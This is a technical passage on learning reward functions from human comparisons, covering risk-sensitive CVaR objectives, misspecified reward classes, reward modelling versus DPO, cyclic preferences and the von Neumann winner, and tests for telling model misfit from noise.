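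The distorted reward model also ranked A first, but not because it accounts for risk. It would rank A first even if the open door were worth a million, and it favours the attempt with the rare return of −18. CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$ scores that attempt at −18, which rules it out. An accurate reward model with an explicit objective lets the developer decide how much caution to apply.

In *RA-PbRL*, Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) developed an algorithm that learns from comparisons and optimises CVaR or similar objectives. They assume a known link function and one fixed reward for each trajectory. A static objective applies the risk measure once to the distribution of total rewards, while a nested objective applies it at every step and is more conservative. Suppose each of two steps earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $\alpha=0.5$. The static CVaR of the total is 0.5, but the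 nested value is 0 because only the worse half of the outcomes counts at each step.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for both kinds of objective, the algorithm's total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average regret per episode goes to zero. Static objectives are easier to interpret, but the best policy for them may depend on what has happened so far as well as on the current state.

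Because each trajectory has one fixed reward, this algorithm can reduce only the risk that shows up in the trajectories. If the log ends at the door, all runs of B have the same fitted reward, so B looks perfectly safe. The same problem arises in one of the paper's motivating examples, a chatbot response that harms only a minority of users. The algorithm can account for those users only if the record shows who they are.

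A similar limit applies to language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective that takes the CVaR over the responses a model might write to a prompt $x$, and then averages over prompts:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{x}\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y))\big],\qquad Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

This discourages a model from occasionally writing a terrible response. But suppose the model always writes the same response, which has a reward of 20 for one user in ten and 0 for the rest. If the reward model scores the response at its average of 2, the CVaR is 2 for every $\alpha$. To penalise the bad outcomes, the developer would need to record what distinguishes the users, or include the spread of rewards for a single response in the CVaR calculation.

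*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies these objectives when some human judgements are corrupted, and it cites a version of DPO that uses a nested risk measure. Corruption is a particular concern here because CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$ depends on only a tenth of the outcomes, so a few wrong judgements about those can change the result.

### Choosing a remedy

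Recording the missing outcome is the best first step, because it helps with every goal and doesn't commit the developer to an attitude towards risk. If nobody can measure the outcome, the choice depends on the goal and on what people are able to judge:

| Goal | Remedy | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected return, and people can score outcomes | Fit numerical scores by squared error | Scores are right on average, and the scale covers rare outcomes |
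| Highest expected return, and people can only compare | Ask about the attempts before their outcomes, and state the odds | People weigh outcomes by their probabilities |
| Few very bad outcomes | Fit a distribution of numerical scores, then optimise CVaR | Enough examples of the worst outcomes |
| Finding out whether something is missing | Fit a distribution to the comparisons and look for a low $r^2$ | Someone investigates the cause |
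| Correct returns when raters see too little | Show them more, or model their beliefs | The judgements and beliefs together determine the returns |

A low $r^2$ can come from missing outcomes, differences between people or inconsistent judgements, and each needs a different response. To check for a missing outcome, the developer can measure a plausible one, such as the coffee's temperature, in a small sample of runs. If adding it to the reward model's input improves predictions on runs the model hasn't seen, it belongs in the record.

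## What to do when no reward function in the class fits

A reward model can keep making the same mistakes however many judgements it learns from. Sometimes the person giving them has a true reward function that the model can't represent, and a richer model would solve the problem. In other cases no reward function fits their judgements, so a richer model doesn't help.

### When the model can't represent the true reward

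The person in the earlier example, who likes the robot to walk at a medium pace, might have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5 for a slow, medium and fast pace. The reward model is again a straight line, so each step up in pace must change the predicted reward by the same amount $w$.

With unlimited Bradley–Terry answers, maximum likelihood minimises

$$\mathbb E_{(\tau_1,\tau_2)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)\,\big\|\,\sigma(\hat G(\tau_1)-\hat G(\tau_2))\big)\Big]$$

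The average runs over the pairs in the dataset, so the pairs that people compare most often have the most influence:

| Slow–medium comparisons for each medium–fast one | Fitted $w$ | Pace with the highest fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.83 | Fast |
| 1 | 0.22 | Fast |
| 1/9 | −0.35 | Slow |

The same person, answering in the same way, produces a robot that hurries or one that dawdles, depending on the mixture. If the class contained $r^*$, any of these mixtures would lead to the correct reward.

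For language models, the response pairs that people compare often come from the starting model. The reward model then fits best on responses that the starting model tends to write, but training moves the policy away from them. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives a better measure of a reward model's quality, its squared error in reward differences between responses from the policy trained on it. That policy doesn't exist when the first comparisons are collected, so there is good reason to collect more after each round of training.

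### Bounds with a term that data can't shrink

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse rewards that are weighted sums of $d_R$ features. They let $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ be the largest error of the closest function in the class. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the cost of the penalty, their bound on the reward lost is

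$$\sqrt{d_R/n}+2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$$

The factor of 2 is there because the model may undervalue the best policy by $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ and overvalue another by the same amount.

That reasoning applies to a policy trained on the closest function, but maximum likelihood may select a different one. In the walking example, the closest line gives rewards of 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Each is wrong by 0.375, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.75. The last row of the table leads to the slow pace, which loses 1. The bound therefore needs a further condition on which pairs people compare.

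Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study a learner that chooses its own actions and sees noisy numerical scores. They leave comparisons to future work. If every function in a class of $N$ is wrong by at least $\zeta$ somewhere, and the best one by no more than that, their bound on total regret over $T$ rounds is proportional to

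$$\frac1\beta\Big(d\,\log(NT/\delta)+T\zeta^2\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting policy, $d$ measures the complexity of the class and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Dividing by $T$ leaves a regret of $\zeta^2/\beta$ per round that more data doesn't remove. With $\zeta=0.1$, this is 0.1 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.01 for $\beta=1$, apart from the constant. A strong penalty helps because it stops the policy from reacting sharply to small errors in the reward. However, regret here includes the penalty, so a low value doesn't mean that the policy earns nearly as much reward as possible.

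Their algorithm needs $\zeta$ as an input, although they describe a wrapper that tries several values. For tasks with $H$ steps, the misspecification term also grows with $H^3$.

### Reward modelling against direct policy training

DPO does not necessarily avoid the problem by having no separate reward model. When the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the best policy, Nika and colleagues' bounds are smaller for whichever method has fewer parameters to estimate. With the best choice of $\beta$, DPO's statistical error is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for reward modelling, where $d_P$ and $d_R$ are the numbers of policy and reward features.

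When the reward is out of reach, Nika and colleagues find that DPO can replace the constant $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ with a term proportional to

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best policy in DPO's class and $\pi^*$ is the best policy of all, both with the penalty included. They shrink this term by lowering $\beta$ as data grows, assuming that the divergence stays bounded. But the product equals the amount by which $\pi_{\theta^*}$ falls short of $\pi^*$, counting the penalty. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the product approaches the actual loss in reward. It can vanish only if the policy class contains nearly optimal policies, so DPO's advantage comes from assuming realisability for the policy.

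Shi and colleagues treat the two classes separately. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and score each policy by its true reward minus the penalty:

| True reward in the reward class | Best policy in the policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Reward modelling does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; reward modelling may not |
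| No | No, and both classes can express the same rewards | The two methods tie |
| No | No, and one class is richer | Either can win |

In the second row, reward modelling has the correct reward and can search for the best policy the network can represent. DPO has a different goal, because it uses the same limited network to match people's answers. In the fourth row, a version of DPO that collects comparisons from its current policy can beat both methods, because its data change as the policy changes.

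Shi and colleagues argue that the second row is more common than the third. A language model writes one token at a time, so at each token the policy has to account for how good the rest of the response is likely to be, whereas a reward model scores the finished text. They also construct a task where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. On this task, reward modelling needs on the order of $k\log d$ comparisons, while DPO needs on the order of $d$. For $k=5$ and $d=1{,}000$, that is about 35 against 1,000, ignoring constants. However, developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, and Shi and colleagues cite a case where the reward model has 6 billion parameters and the policy has 175 billion.

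They tested the theory on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model. They used another model's scores as the true reward and froze layers to weaken either side. The results matched the second and third rows. When both sides were weak, the methods did not tie, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward modelling also learned more from the same data. The experiments used one small model and three runs per setting, so the results illustrate the theory but can't show which row describes a modern system.

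### When preferences form a cycle

Now suppose three people each rank three delivery routes without error:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three people rank three options as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. If one of them, chosen at random, answers each question, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. Each person's answers fit a reward function, but no single reward function fits the pooled answers, because it would have to satisfy $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible.

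Fitting a Bradley–Terry model still gives an answer. If people compare each pair equally often, maximum likelihood makes the predicted number of wins for each route equal the actual number. For A, this means

$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\sigma(r_A-r_C)=\tfrac23+\tfrac13=1$$

and the equations for B and C have the same form. Equal rewards satisfy all three. The loss is convex, so the only other solutions add a constant to every reward. The best fit therefore predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is 0.693 per comparison, whereas a model that knew the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637.

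The fit again depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compare A with B and B with C each nine times as often as A with C, the fitted rewards for A, B and C are about 1, 0.5 and 0. The model then predicts that people choose A over C 73% of the time, although they choose C 67% of the time.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same cycle to examine whether a richer representation helps. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers and then scores the list, so responses with identical lists get identical scores. The paper splits the excess loss into embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce.

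If the representation can't distinguish A from C, the best fit still predicts 50% everywhere, and the excess loss of 0.057 is all embedding loss. A representation that distinguishes all three routes leaves the excess loss at 0.057, but all of it is then agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues found that embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as they added dimensions, both in simulated data and in people's preferences about jokes and sushi. They report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate size and conclude that a representation can be too rich. That conclusion doesn't follow from the two parts alone. If each larger representation keeps all the distinctions of the smaller one, it can reproduce every reward function the smaller one could, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Any increase in the total must then come from something else, such as incomplete training or too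 few comparisons. The decomposition is more useful for showing that a larger reward model can't remove the loss that remains once the embedding loss is small.

### The von Neumann winner

Giving up $r^*$ means choosing a different goal for the policy. The von Neumann winner, also called the minimax winner, is a probability distribution $p$ over options that wins at least half the time against every alternative:

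$$\sum_a p(a)\,P(a\succ b)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\quad\text{for every } b$$

where an option counts as beating itself half the time. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take this idea from the theory of voting. It is the best strategy in a game where two players each name an option and the one whose option people prefer wins. A minimax theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists.

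Suppose the policy picks routes A, B and C in the cycle with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. Its pick beats A with probability $\tfrac12p_A+\tfrac13p_B+\tfrac23p_C$. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this is at least one half exactly when $p_C\ge p_B$. The conditions for B and C are $p_A\ge p_C$ and $p_B\ge p_A$. All three conditions hold only if the policy picks each route with probability 1/3. The three fitted rewards are equal, so a policy that maximises them may always pick A, even though people prefer C to A two times in three.

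The two approaches can also lead to different choices. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks A first because A wins 65% of its comparisons. The von Neumann winner assigns probability 2/3 to C and 1/6 each to A and B.

In this example, the policy picks B one time in six, even though 90% of people consider B worse than A. The winner also does not depend on how much people care, so a narrow majority with a mild preference counts for more than a minority facing serious harm.

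Losing the score for each response creates practical difficulties. With 100 responses to one prompt, a reward function needs only 99 score differences, but unrestricted preferences involve 4,950 separate probabilities, one for each pair. A system that learns these probabilities must also compare each response with at least one other to evaluate it during training.

Swamy and colleagues state that if a reward function explains the preferences, the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy. This is true when each option has a single outcome, but not always when outcomes are random and people compare what happened. In the earlier side-door example, the door had the higher average return, but people preferred the corridor 66% of the time, so the corridor would be the von Neumann winner.

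### Experiments without a reward model

Swamy and colleagues find the von Neumann winner by having one policy play against itself. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), compares each new trajectory with a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100, and uses the share of comparisons it wins as its reward. They divide that reward equally among the trajectory's steps and train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They prove that the average of the policies over training approaches this winner.

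The SPO experiments all used simulated preferences. For a fair comparison with reward modelling, the reward model was updated as the policy changed. With three options and cyclic preferences pooled from three groups, SPO almost exactly matched the von Neumann winner across many group sizes. Reward modelling typically ended up choosing one option every time.

On standard robot tasks where a true reward determined every answer, SPO matched or beat reward modelling. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the answers at random, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. They suggest that a reward model averages out errors across many comparisons, and that SPO doesn't because it uses each answer directly. So dropping the reward model can be a mistake when the real problem is noise.

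In a further test, the simulated judge preferred as much reward as possible but limited how much the robot could collect in the last quarter of a run. SPO learned to collect more reward early on, but reward modelling often didn't. This failure came from the model class, because the reward model had to score each step separately and the judge's preferences could be expressed by a score for the whole trajectory.

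Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, extend the approach to language models and add the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They drop the assumption of a reward function but still assume that their class contains the true preference function. Their guarantee for a fixed dataset also depends on how well the data cover the responses that the final policy and its possible opponents would produce. They doubt that real datasets cover these responses well enough, because policies move very far from the starting model during training, so they recommend collecting new comparisons as training proceeds.

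Ye and colleagues also used the same preference data to train Bradley–Terry reward models and models that take both responses as input and predict which one people prefer. On a public benchmark, the second kind was more accurate on reasoning questions, at 80.7% against 74.2% for a small language model and 94.8% against 87.8% for a larger one. In the other categories, the two kinds differed by less than two percentage points. The paper presents this as a reason to use general preference models, but it isn't evidence of cyclic preferences, because comparing two solutions side by side may simply make a mistake easier to spot.

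### Judgements about something other than the return

A person can have a reward function and still give answers that don't match the return, which is the sum of rewards. Suppose one clip shows a van collecting a coin while driving away from its destination, and another shows it driving towards the destination. The first clip has the higher return, but someone who judges by regret prefers the second. A learner that assumes people judge by return may infer that this person dislikes coins.

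The developer can change the learner's model of the person, as Knox and colleagues did, or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the second option in their delivery game without random transitions. They taught every participant the true rewards, then tried to steer them towards judging by summed rewards or by regret:

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed rewards | Shift towards regret |
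|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number beside each path | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training in one game, then judging another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Significant but small | Small, not significant |

Showing the number requires knowing the true reward, so only the other three could work in practice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Untrained people were already close to judging by regret, which also left less room for a shift.

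Training people to judge by summed rewards in the same game made their answers fit the summed-reward model much better, but the rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal driving less often than those learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to limits on what can be learned about the reward from judgments based on summed rewards. A developer should therefore choose a model that can identify the reward before training people to follow it.

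People's beliefs about a system's ability can also affect their judgements. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. They propose that people judge each action by how well it would turn out if the car then drove as they expect it to. In their theory, the most useful belief is one that matches what the car can achieve after training.

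Under restrictive conditions, a belief about an action's value that is off by $\delta$ provably lowers expected return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times the error when $\gamma=0.9$. An experiment in a simulated grid with cliffs varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the judge thought it did. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. When the agent moved at random half the time, assuming a perfect agent lowered return by about 1.1 points compared with the correct belief.

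Dandekar and colleagues ran an experiment in which one group of people watched a video of a self-driving car behaving safely, another watched it crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then chose between pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen safe driving ($p=0.015$), but neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Dandekar and colleagues conclude that beliefs about ability influence preferences. The crashes may also have made people care more about safety in general, which would change the reward itself. Either way, everyone compared the same clips, so no fixed function of the clips can explain the difference between the groups.

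### Telling misfit from noise

Cycles in the preferences are the most obvious sign that no reward function in the class fits, but many cycles in small datasets arise by chance. If three options are equally good and each pair is compared once, the answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time. In a real cycle, the majority preference for each pair persists as more answers are collected.

Dong and colleagues' check uses the probabilities as well as the majorities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any loop must add up to zero:

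$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}+\log\frac{P(B\succ C)}{P(C\succ B)}+\log\frac{P(C\succ A)}{P(A\succ C)}=0$$

In the cycle, the sum is $3\log2\approx2.08$. With 100 answers per pair, its standard error is about 0.37, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the sum can also differ from zero when the majorities don't form a cycle. In the earlier example with 10% of answers flipped, it was about 0.78, although the flips didn't change the order of the options.

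Calibration can also reveal misfit, but the usual check may miss it. The check groups comparisons by predicted probability and tests whether, for example, predictions of 70% come true 70% of the time. In the cycle, every prediction is 50%. If the options appear in random order, the first one wins half the time, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. In the walking example with equal numbers of comparisons, the model predicts that the faster pace wins 55% of the time, which is also correct on average. The errors appear only when the researcher looks at each pair separately. The faster pace wins 73% of the time between slow and medium, but 38% between medium and fast.

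For pairs with repeated answers, the researcher can combine these errors into one test statistic:

$$X^2=\sum_{\text{pairs}} n\,\frac{(\text{observed share}-\text{predicted share})^2}{\text{predicted share}\times(1-\text{predicted share})}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent answers for each pair. With three options and a Bradley–Terry model, random variation alone pushes $X^2$ above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The cycle gives about 33 with 100 answers per pair, but only 3.3 with ten.

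An error rate that stops falling as data grows is weaker evidence, because noise also sets a limit. In the cycle, the best possible accuracy is 67% and the reward model gets 50%. Someone who saw only the 50% might conclude that people were answering at random. Repeated answers to the same pairs show how predictable people are, and the researcher can then try different models on new comparisons:

| What improves predictions | Likely problem |
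|---|---|
| A larger reward model, or one with more of the record as input | The original class was too small, or its input left something out |
| Separate reward models for each person | People have different reward functions |
| Only a model that sees both options together | Preferences that no single score can reproduce |
| None of these, and repeated answers vary as much as the errors suggest | Noise |

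The order matters, because a model that sees both options may also improve predictions when the original reward model was simply too small.

If everyone holds the same belief about the system's ability, none of these models would reveal that people are judging that ability. To check for this, the researcher can give two randomly assigned groups different information about what the system can do and ask both groups about the same clips.
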